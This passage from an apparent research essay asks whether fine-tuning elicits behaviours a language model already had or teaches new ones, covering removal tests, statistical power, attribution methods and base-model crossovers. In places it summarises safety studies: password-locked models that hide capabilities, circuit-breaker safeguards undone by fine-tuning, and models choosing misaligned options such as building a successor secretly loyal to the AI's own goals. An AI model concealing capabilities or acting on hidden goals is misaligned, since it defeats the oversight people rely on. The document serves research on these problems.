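All of these experiments infer whether a behaviour was already latent from how easily a model learns it. In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed looking at the model's possible responses instead, to see whether training changes the probabilities of behaviours the model could already reach or lets it reach new ones.

They call their account a free-energy perspective, after the quantity in physics that balances low energy against high entropy. Many kinds of reinforcement learning have a similar balance, because they reward good responses but penalise the model for moving far from its starting distribution. The ideal result is

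$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q$ is the probability after training. $R$ is the reward, which acts as negative energy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. SFT fits the same formula if the reward is $\beta\ln(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$, so that responses more common in the demonstrations than in the starting model count as rewarded.

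Suppose a model gives response A 1% of the time and response B the other 99%. A earns 0.5 more reward than B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of A by $e^5$, or about 148, so the model now gives A about 60% of the time. The change could easily look like a new ability. If A had started at one in a million, the same training would have raised it to only about 0.015%.

Li and Liu sort behaviours by how far they are from the model's ordinary output. The model already produces behaviours in "basins" reliably, while those in the "tails" are rare but appear with enough samples. Making either kind more common is elicitation. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a sequence of unlikely steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. A search that checks each step and retries only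 the failures would need about 40 step attempts on average. Li and Liu regard making these behaviours accessible as closer to creation, even though the model could already perform every step. The furthest behaviours are those the model can't reach at all without new information or a different way of learning.

On this account, the type of training doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. Reinforcement learning may only amplify rare responses, while SFT on a stronger model's responses can extend what the student can do. Li and Liu acknowledge that reachability depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the computing budget, so a claim that training created a capability should specify them.

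The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why training on programming prompts changes the answers to political ones. This is an important limitation for studying substitutable data. The formula can still help classify the change if researchers know what political answers the model could give before training.

### Sampling the starting model

The obvious way to find out is to ask the starting model the same question many times. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent samples is

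$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A behaviour with a rate of 0.1% has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Li and Liu consider success with a larger sampling budget the key evidence that training has only amplified a rare behaviour.

*TeachBench* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model tutors another in conversation, uses this idea to estimate latent capability by comparing the student's success with one attempt and with 64. The best tutor raised single-attempt accuracy by 7.63 percentage points, but the student already came close to its ceiling when given many attempts. *TeachBench* calls this teaching, but it is mostly elicitation in the sense used here.

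A success among many samples can also be luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing will almost certainly produce the right answer within 64 attempts. Grader errors can cause a similar problem when measuring habits such as validating feelings. A grader that wrongly detects the behaviour in 1% of answers will do so at least once in 64 answers 47% of the time. Comparing the behaviour's rate with the grader's error rate gives better evidence than a single appearance.

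Failing to find the behaviour is even weaker evidence. If it appears in none of 1,000 samples, its rate is probably below about 0.3%, but only for those prompts and that sampling method. A different prompt might elicit it much more often, as Rosser and Lee's openings did for some habits of OLMo 3.

Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities show that such a search can fail badly. Researchers train a model to conceal a capability unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover it without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) found that on a coding task only fine-tuning brought the hidden capability back, so someone who had only tried prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

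In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on good demonstrations restored performance almost to the unlocked level on every task except writing critiques of code. On one multiple-choice benchmark, 512 examples worked little better than four. Demonstrations from a weaker model also helped, and the fine-tuned model outperformed the model that wrote them. This is useful evidence that the capability was already latent, because copying the demonstrations wouldn't by itself explain the extra performance. But these models had been trained to perform worse than they could, so ordinary latent capabilities may be easier to find by sampling.

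### Do the measures work for habits?

Most of this work concerns tasks with right answers, whereas many behaviours in leave-out tests are habits of style or attitude. A comforting reply can take thousands of forms, so most of its bits reflect wording rather than whether it validates the user's feelings. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, because a model often learns the format of its answers first, which can hide how it learns the task. Excluding format doesn't help with a habit like using bold text, because the format is the behaviour being measured.

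EDL also averages over all the test prompts, so a taught habit could look negligible if it affects only a few of them. If learning to validate feelings saves 2 bits on each emotional message, and these make up 1% of the test data, the average improvement is only 0.02 bits per example.

A bigger obstacle is that EDL requires training and test data to come from the same distribution. If a model trains on programming problems and its political answers change, EDL measures what it learned about programming. Testing the model on political questions instead would subtract the number of bits needed to encode one kind of text from the number needed to encode another, and the proof that EDL is non-negative on average would no longer apply.

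Existing methods partly cover behaviours without an answer key. *Bits That Count* includes instruction following, which often has no single right answer, and Li and Liu's account explicitly covers style and format. Sampling needs only a grader. An experimenter could also extend the parameter experiments to these behaviours by limiting the number of trainable parameters and counting how often the habit appears.

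Another objection is that EDL depends on the training algorithm. If a lower learning rate spread the fast learner's improvement over 200 examples instead of 20, its EDL would rise from 15 bits to 150, even with the same model and data. Donoway and colleagues reply that this reflects a real difference in how efficiently the algorithms learn, and that comparisons should keep the algorithm fixed. Fixing the algorithm makes comparisons fair, but a single EDL value still isn't a property of the model alone.

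A model may also learn a behaviour with little training because the behaviour is simple rather than latent. For example, a chatbot trained to end every answer with an invented word would probably learn to do so from a few examples, even though it had never written the word before.

The best reply comes from experiments that change what a model knows while keeping the task the same. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the task didn't change, its simplicity can't explain the reduction. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments that link the EDL patterns to prior knowledge.

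These experiments show that models need less fine-tuning to learn something when they have relevant prior knowledge, but not that everything learned with little fine-tuning relies on such knowledge. Sampling from the starting model can help determine whether a particular habit does. If the model sometimes validates feelings and a few examples make it do so regularly, elicitation is the natural explanation. If the habit never appears in the samples, it may be simple enough to learn quickly from scratch, or it may be present but well hidden. Drawing more samples would then be less informative than comparing how much fine-tuning the model needs to learn the habit with how much a similar model needs without the relevant earlier training.

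## What must a removal test include before a null result means anything?

When a behaviour survives deleting the top-ranked examples, other data may be substituting for them. But a null result can also come from too few test questions, an unlucky training run, a bad ranking, deleting too few examples, or a model that trained badly. An experimenter has to rule out these explanations before concluding that the data are substitutable.

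### How many test questions?

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 60% of its answers after a random deletion and 50% after a ranked one. With 100 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 24. If the true difference is 10 points, a test of this size will detect it only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target for statistical power, takes

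$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

questions per model. These figures assume that the questions are independent, that the two models' scores are unrelated, and that retraining on the same data would always give the same model.

The second assumption is usually too pessimistic. Both models normally answer the same questions and tend to show the behaviour on the same ones, so comparing them question by question cancels much of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired comparison as

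$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. With $\rho = 0.5$, the margin in the example falls from 14 points to 10, and the number of questions for 80% power falls from 385 to 193. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, taking four answers per question halves the variance.

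Related questions increase the standard error, because ten versions each of ten questions carry less information than 100 separate questions. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent.

A statistically non-significant difference doesn't show that a deletion had no effect, even in a well-powered test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would regard as negligible and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Under the same simple assumptions, showing that a deletion changed a behaviour with a 50% rate by less than five percentage points takes about 1,700 questions per model.

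### Variation between training runs

More questions give a more precise comparison of two particular models, but another pair trained on the same two datasets might differ by a different amount. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, separates the sources of noise in a way that also suits language models. With $S$ training runs, $Q$ questions and $K$ answers to each question, the variance of a model's average score is

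$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}\times\text{question}}^2}{SQ}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{SQK}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{Q}$$

The last term reflects how hard the questions are for every model, and it cancels when both models answer the same questions. The first term reflects real differences between training runs, and only more runs can reduce it.

That term can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the behaviour in the example varied this much, one run per dataset would leave a margin of at least 12 points even with unlimited questions. With 385 unpaired questions,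 the margin would be back to 14. Five runs per dataset would cut the part of the margin due to training to about 5.5 points.

Researchers have to measure the spread between runs on the behaviour under study, because it differs so much between measures. The three Greek models varied in accuracy, but all of them reasoned almost entirely in Greek. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimated that detecting a gap of the same size would take from 3 to 94 runs, depending on which groups of speakers were compared. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) needed few runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on source code memorised 3.71% of sequences. That fell to 3.65% when a random tenth of the data was removed, and to 1.86% when the tenth ranked most at risk of memorisation was removed instead. Results varied by only about 0.02 percentage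 points across three seeds.

Single-example removals need far more runs, which is why the January 2026 *LoRIF* experiment on GPT-2 small repeated its 50 removals with 50 seeds. Within a seed, every model started from the same weights and trained on the same batches of eight sequences. The deleted sequence left its batch one short, so the rest of the data stayed in the same order. The researchers averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds, then compared the two on 487 test passages. The rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Influence scores therefore predicted the effects of single removals only moderately well, though some noise may have remained even after 50 runs.

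This design follows *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), which treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, deleting an example changes the distribution, and the shift in its average is only one measure of that change. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A leave-out test that compares only averages could miss a similar effect. If a behaviour appears in 50% of answers in every run on the full data, and in either 10% or 90% with equal chance after a deletion, its average hasn't changed, but the deleted examples clearly mattered. Reporting each run separately would reveal this.

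### Was the ranking any good?

A positive control tests the attribution method on a behaviour with a known source, usually one the experimenter has planted. One deletion removes the planted examples, identified by their labels, to check that the behaviour can be removed and that the test can detect its removal. A second deletion removes the examples the method ranks highest. If the behaviour remains after the first deletion, the problem lies in the retraining or the measurement, and if it remains only after the second, the problem lies in the ranking. Rosser and Lee made both deletions in their test with risky financial advice.

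Rankings can fail for mundane reasons. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes an early version of BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning. It kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient. Those numbers covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and left out the planted word, so no ranking based on them could have contained information about that word. In another case, a training run silently resumed from a checkpoint left by an earlier attempt. A leave-out test with this fault could produce a false null, because the checkpoint might already contain what the model learned from the deleted examples.

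A ranking can also be partly due to chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that swapping the order of two images of the same digit greatly changed an image's influence score. They propose scoring an example by how easily one could distinguish training with it from training without it, given the normal variation in training. Their method estimates this from a single training run and found planted examples that shifted the opinions Llama 3.1 8B expressed.

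A method that succeeds with a planted source may not work on a diffuse behaviour, because planted examples are usually concentrated and easy to recognise. Nautiyal concentrated the source deliberately, since a method can be tested only where there is a cause to find, and acknowledges that a simple text search would have found nearly all the right examples. By contrast, Nautiyal cites a study by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out with a probe would have removed much of the data.

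A series of controls of increasing difficulty would better show where a method stops working. The experimenter could plant a habit in 50, 500 and then 5,000 examples, make it less explicit each time, and spread it over unrelated subjects. The deletions should be the same size as in the main test. A method that passes only the easiest control gives little reason to trust a null result on an ordinary chatbot habit.

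### How much data has to go?

Suppose a share $f$ of the training examples contribute equally to a behaviour. On average, a share $f$ of the examples in a random deletion are contributing ones, while a perfect ranking deletes only contributing examples until none are left. Up to that point, the ranked deletion removes $1/f$ times as many contributing examples as a random deletion of the same size. That is 125 times as many if 0.8% of the data contribute, but only 1.25 times as many if 80% do.

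The table shows how many contributing examples remain in a dataset of 25,000, assuming a perfect ranking.

| Share of data deleted | 200 strong causes: ranked deletion | 200 strong causes: random deletion | 20,000 weak causes: ranked deletion | 20,000 weak causes: random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 198 | 19,750 | 19,800 |
| 10% | 0 | 180 | 17,500 | 18,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
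| 80% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 200 |

A removal test needs removal curves, which plot the behaviour against the amount of data deleted, for both ranked and random deletion, and they have to continue almost to total removal. If the behaviour has a few strong causes, a small ranked deletion ends it and a random one doesn't. But if it has many weak causes, deleting 10% of the data leaves almost the same number of causes whether the deletion is ranked or random, so even a perfect ranking would barely beat chance. If the behaviour saturates, the two curves may separate only near the end.

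Rosser and Lee's curves for both-sides framing fell together, as they would if the framing had many weak causes. But a useless ranking would give the same result, so a removal curve also needs a positive control.

The *LoRIF* experiments include a curve from a real dataset of about 233,000 text blocks. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on ten test passages. Deleting the top-ranked blocks for each passage had these effects, averaged over three seeds:

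| Blocks deleted | Change in perplexity: highest-ranked | Change in perplexity: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The 128 highest-ranked blocks made up 0.2% of the largest deletion but produced about 7% of its effect, so some blocks mattered far more than others. Most of the effect still came from the thousands of lower-ranked blocks, which an experimenter who stopped at 128 would have missed.

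Another approach is to delete in rounds, scoring the remaining examples again after each retraining. If bereavement conversations and parcel replies can each teach a chatbot to validate feelings, the first ranking may contain only the bereavement conversations. After those are deleted, the retrained model learns the habit from the parcel replies, so a method that uses the model's gradients or activations has a better chance of finding those replies. The behaviour should collapse after a few rounds if it has a few strong sources, but if it has many weak ones, it should decline slowly and each round should turn up different examples. Repetition doesn't help a judge that reads only the documents, because it would give them the same scores every time.

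Removing whole sources or categories avoids the need to rank individual examples. The experimenter trains once without each category and once on each category alone. If one strong source is responsible, removing its category should end the behaviour, and training on that category alone should produce it. If the causes are spread out, the behaviour should survive every single removal and appear after training on any of several categories. Rosser and Lee's models showed the behaviour after training only on code, which is consistent with spread-out causes.

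A category can also contain a few examples with a strong effect. To check for them, a test should use random examples from the same category as its control. In an experiment Ai2 describes, researchers made OLMo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category of its pretraining data. The model's score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from that category. Unlearning alters a finished model instead of retraining it, but the same comparison would work in a leave-out test.

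### When less data means a worse model

A model trained on little data after a large deletion may be worse at everything. The experimenter should therefore measure general ability alongside the behaviour, for example by counting usable answers and testing mathematics and instruction-following. Rosser and Lee used this kind of check to recognise that their apparent success with ethical frameworks came from a failed training run. The Greek model that scored 68.7% also failed to put its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

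A failed training run can also create a false null. If the random-deletion model happens to train badly, its behaviour score may fall as far as the ranked-deletion model's, hiding a real advantage of the ranking over random deletion.

The number of training steps should also stay fixed. Otherwise, a smaller dataset means shorter training. If a behaviour normally fades during fine-tuning, shorter training leaves more of it, which could cancel the effect of deleting the data that produces it. *LoRIF* warns that its comparisons with the full dataset include an effect of this kind. However, deleting the highest- and lowest-ranked quarters shortened training equally, so the perplexity gap of about 17 points between them must come from the choice of blocks.

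Repeating the remaining examples keeps the number of steps constant, but the model might memorise them. After a 99% deletion, it would train on each remaining example 100 times as often. The random control should use the same amount of repetition, so that the risk of memorisation is the same for both models.

It also helps to measure the behaviour at several points in training, because a single measurement at the end can miss an effect that fades. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* replaced the responses in abstention-encouraging examples, and the models often changed a lot early on and then drifted back.

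### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, removing one training response can change all the later ones, because the model generates them itself. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to run the test. In replay, the experimenter skips the update from one response but trains on the later responses from the original run. In recollection, the altered model generates new responses from that point on.

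Suppose a model shows an odd habit in 1% of its responses, and an early reward for it raises this to 20%. GRPO learns only from groups whose responses receive different rewards. With groups of four, the increase takes the share of groups containing the habit from about 4% to 59%, so later training has about 15 times as many chances to reinforce it. Replay keeps the later responses that resulted from the early reward, and these may teach the habit even when the early response is removed. Recollection might produce a model that never acquires the habit. A null result from replay therefore doesn't show that the early response was unimportant.

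Rege proves that replay results can't, in general, determine the effect measured by recollection, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. In ordinary SFT, the later data don't depend on the model, so replay and recollection don't differ in this way. Recollection is the more realistic test, but it probably needs more runs because the model generates different responses each time.

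In October 2026, Nautiyal used BehaviorTrace to test whether gradient-based attribution could find the responses that had taught a planted behaviour. After a short round of SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B received a bonus during GRPO for responses containing the made-up word "QZXBT". The behaviour score was the share of 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz", another made-up word, that led the model to write "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, leave-out retraining confirmed that the rewarded responses mattered.

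| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing rewarded responses (earlier version) | 35 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Fall after removing as many random responses (earlier version) | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Behaviour after full training (main version) | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Ranking by gradient direction (main version) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ranking by gradient size (main version) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

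The last two rows give the probability that a method ranks a response with the behaviour above one without it, after adjusting for fluency, so 0.5 is chance. With 20 prompts, a 15-point fall means three prompts changed. That would be weak evidence from one run, but the agreement across three seeds is more convincing.

The attribution results were much less stable. Gradient direction, which is meant to identify the behaviour, beat chance on two seeds, and gradient size, which is not specific to any behaviour, beat chance on two others. A researcher with only one run could therefore have found either measure better than chance, depending on the seed. Generating new responses from the seed 1 model also lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly above chance.

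An easier task was to find the training steps that contained rewarded responses. The gradient methods did this four to five times better than chance, but so did ranking steps by gradient size alone. GRPO needs differences in reward to learn, and the planted bonus created them, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything. Among those steps, none of the methods did noticeably better than chance.

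Fluency, the average probability the model gave to a response's tokens, caused a similar problem for individual responses. By the time of the analysis, 82–93% of responses contained the planted word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency therefore predicted the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. Any attribution method in this setting has to outperform both fluency and gradient size before its ranking counts as evidence about the behaviour.

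On all three seeds, the gradient from the tokens of "QZXBT" alone did point in a similar direction to a target built from places where the word naturally occurred in the model's responses. With a target that put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Over a whole response, the other tokens obscured the signal, much as filler text did in Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better, but Nautiyal tested this on only one made-up word, and a habit such as sycophancy has no single token to score.

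## Does survival after removal point to pretraining or to redundant fine-tuning data?

A behaviour can survive the deletion of its top-ranked examples for at least five reasons. The model may have learned it in pretraining, in which case almost any fine-tuning could bring it out. The model may also have learned it in mid-training. The fine-tuning data may be redundant, with so many similar examples that plenty remain after the deletion. The behaviour may be spread diffusely through the data, if the model that wrote the responses has it and leaves slight traces of it in all its text. Or the test may have failed, for example because the ranking missed the examples that taught the behaviour.

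### How far survival moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence in one explanation over another:

$$\frac{P(\text{pretraining}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{redundancy}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{pretraining})}{P(\text{redundancy})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{pretraining})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{redundancy})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a behaviour has a 0.95 chance of surviving the deletion if it came from pretraining and a 0.90 chance if it came from redundant fine-tuning data. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so someone who began at even odds would end up 51% confident that the behaviour came from pretraining. Survival is likely under both explanations, so observing it barely helps to choose between them.

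Finding the behaviour in the starting model might have a probability of 0.8 if the behaviour came from pretraining and 0.1 if it came from redundant fine-tuning data. Finding it would then multiply the odds of pretraining by eight, which would move someone from 50% to 89%. It would take 39 independent survivals to move the odds that far. Failing to find the behaviour would have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and would divide the odds by 4.5.

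Survival is much more informative about whether a few strong examples caused the behaviour than about whether pretraining or redundant data did. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first, and the behaviour has a 5% chance of surviving if a few strong examples caused it but would almost certainly survive otherwise. Survival then lowers the probability that a few strong examples were the cause from 33% to under 3%. If there is also a 40% chance that the ranking was useless and the behaviour would have survived regardless, the probability drops only to 18%. How strongly survival counts against a small, removable source therefore depends on the controls in the previous section, though even perfect controls don't help to separate pretraining from redundancy.

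Likelihood ratios multiply only if the results are independent under each explanation. Training on code alone and training on science problems alone aren't independent tests if the same models wrote both sets of responses, so the second run adds less evidence than the first.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Several other experiments have outcomes that the rival explanations predict differently.

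| Test | If the behaviour appears | If it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the starting model in the role of an assistant | It was latent before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning taught it, or the prompts failed to reveal it |
| Fine-tune on a narrow, unrelated slice, such as code | It was latent, or the teacher's style carries it | More direct examples elsewhere in the data are needed |
| Keep the prompts but use responses from an unrelated teacher that lacks the behaviour | It was latent, or the prompts bring it out | The original teacher's responses mattered, or the new ones suppress it |
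| Remove the whole category of examples that show it | It was latent, or other categories can produce it | Examples in that category taught or elicited it |
| Use the same fine-tuning data on a different base model | The data carry it, or both base models had it | The first base model supplied something the second lacks |

Most test results are consistent with two explanations, so the pattern across several tests is more informative than any single result. If many direct examples taught the behaviour, it should be absent from the starting model and from a model trained on code alone, and it should disappear when the whole category is removed. If the behaviour comes from the teacher's style, it should remain when the category is removed but disappear when the teacher is changed. If it was already latent in the starting model, it should usually remain after either change.

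Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of mid-training by repeating the tests on a checkpoint saved between the two. This isn't always possible, because a model at that stage may hardly be able to act as an assistant, as Rosser and Lee found with OLMo 3.

The code-only test doesn't establish that the liberal lean Rosser and Lee saw was present before fine-tuning, because the coding examples could have taught it even without political content. Selecting examples by subject leaves the teachers unchanged. These were mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which work through each problem at length before answering. Their coding examples can contain a good deal of ordinary prose that shows how the teacher weighs options, hedges and treats the user. A student that learns to write like this could move towards the teacher's other habits too.

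This worry is not only theoretical, since Google DeepMind's teacher-replacement experiments found that two traits followed the teacher even though the prompts came from Ai2's dataset. The missing control is to give the same programming problems to several teachers, including one whose political answers lean the other way, and train a student on each teacher's code. If all the students lean the same way, the lean probably came from the starting model, but if each leans towards its own teacher, it came from the code.

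Sampling from the model before SFT doesn't rule out the teacher as the source of a behavior either, because QwQ also generated some of the reasoning in OLMo 3's mid-training data. A behavior that was already latent when SFT began may still have come from QwQ during mid-training.

### Exchanging fine-tuning data between base models

The last test in the table works best when run in both directions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether cognitive biases follow the base model or the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination. Each dataset is normally used with only one of the models.

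They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. In a test of anchoring, for example, both prompts ask a manager how much testing equipment to allocate to a project, but one first asks whether the share should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic difference and a positive score matches the usual human bias. These are the averages for four of the biases:

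| Bias | OLMo + Tülu 2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tülu 2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (on valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is, depended on the base model. All six OLMo models scored below zero, and all six T5 models scored above zero. The framing effect also depended on the base model. The halo effect depended on the combination of base model and fine-tuning dataset, since Tülu 2 produced more of it than Flan in OLMo but less in T5. The certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over better gambles, was mostly noise, and its sign changed between seeds in three of the four combinations.

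Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between models with different bases was 12% larger than between models with the same base. For fine-tuning datasets, the difference was 4%. On the silhouette score, where 1 means perfectly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is a weak grouping, and much of the variation followed neither factor. Itzhak and colleagues also found that the base model mattered more than the dataset in six publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other groups had fully fine-tuned on one of two datasets.

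Neither base model showed a belief bias distinguishable from zero (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03), but each model moved in its own direction whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. Someone who had sampled only the base models would have missed this and concluded that fine-tuning taught the bias. Perhaps the base models had a tendency they couldn't yet express. They scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gets 25%, so their answers to the bias questions may also have been close to random.

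OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and the crossover can't separate the effects of these differences. The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual, using adapters and a sample of 350,000 Flan examples instead of 15 million. The published Flan-T5 has a belief-bias score of 0.50, five times the average for the T5 models that Itzhak and colleagues trained on Flan. So the direction of the bias may come from the base model while its strength depends heavily on fine-tuning.

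Opinions seem to follow the fine-tuning data more closely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. They asked 550 questions about topics such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The general pattern held in both model families.

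Bhatia and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. Most of the shift towards neutral answers on immigration came within the first 9% of training, which could mean that fine-tuning was selecting a stance the model could already take. Excess description length would be a better guide to this than the speed of the shift. Still, the two studies need not conflict. Chat data contain plenty of opinions on immigration, so fine-tuning can teach a stance on it directly. They probably contain few examples that would teach a model to be swayed by a 74% anchor, which leaves more room for the base model's influence.

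A crossover also compares only the models and datasets in it. Any behaviour would look like a product of pretraining if the two datasets were nearly identical, or of fine-tuning if the two base models were. The answer "mostly pretraining" is therefore about the differences between OLMo and T5 and between Tülu 2 and Flan, and a different pair of models or datasets could give a different answer.

### Changing pretraining and holding fine-tuning fixed

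To isolate the effect of pretraining text, researchers have to train the same architecture from scratch on different data and then give every version the same later training. This is expensive, so few such experiments exist, and most use small models.

The clearest results concern knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents and lowered scores on a test of this knowledge without noticeably harming general ability. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant papers, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training.

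Another comparison in the study is even more relevant to substitutable data. Circuit breaking leaves pretraining alone and trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a forbidden subject comes up. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken models on harmless, unrelated Wikipedia text, the method quickly stopped working and the knowledge returned. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from the same text, which makes this an unusually clear example of fine-tuning data eliciting knowledge without teaching it.

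Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise reduced models' medical abilities by filtering pretraining data, and found that removing individual tokens harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. But knowledge is an easier case than habits, because a fact about a pathogen has to come from text about pathogens, whereas a habit such as presenting both sides could come from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information if a prompt supplied it, so a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still be willing to help with it.

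For dispositions, the best evidence comes from experiments with text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained four models of the same size as O'Brien's: one on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing the harmful option in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them choosing the safe one. All four models then answered 4,174 two-option questions. A typical question asks whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own.

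| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices on scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and preference tuning. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the 25-point gap must come from the pretraining text or from chance differences between training runs. No leave-out test of the SFT data could have revealed an effect of the pretraining text, because every retrained model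 would have started from the same checkpoint.

One result complicates the idea that the effects of pretraining simply persist through fine-tuning. The model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to an undesirable behaviour during pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, the effect of a pretraining document can reverse depending on the training that follows.

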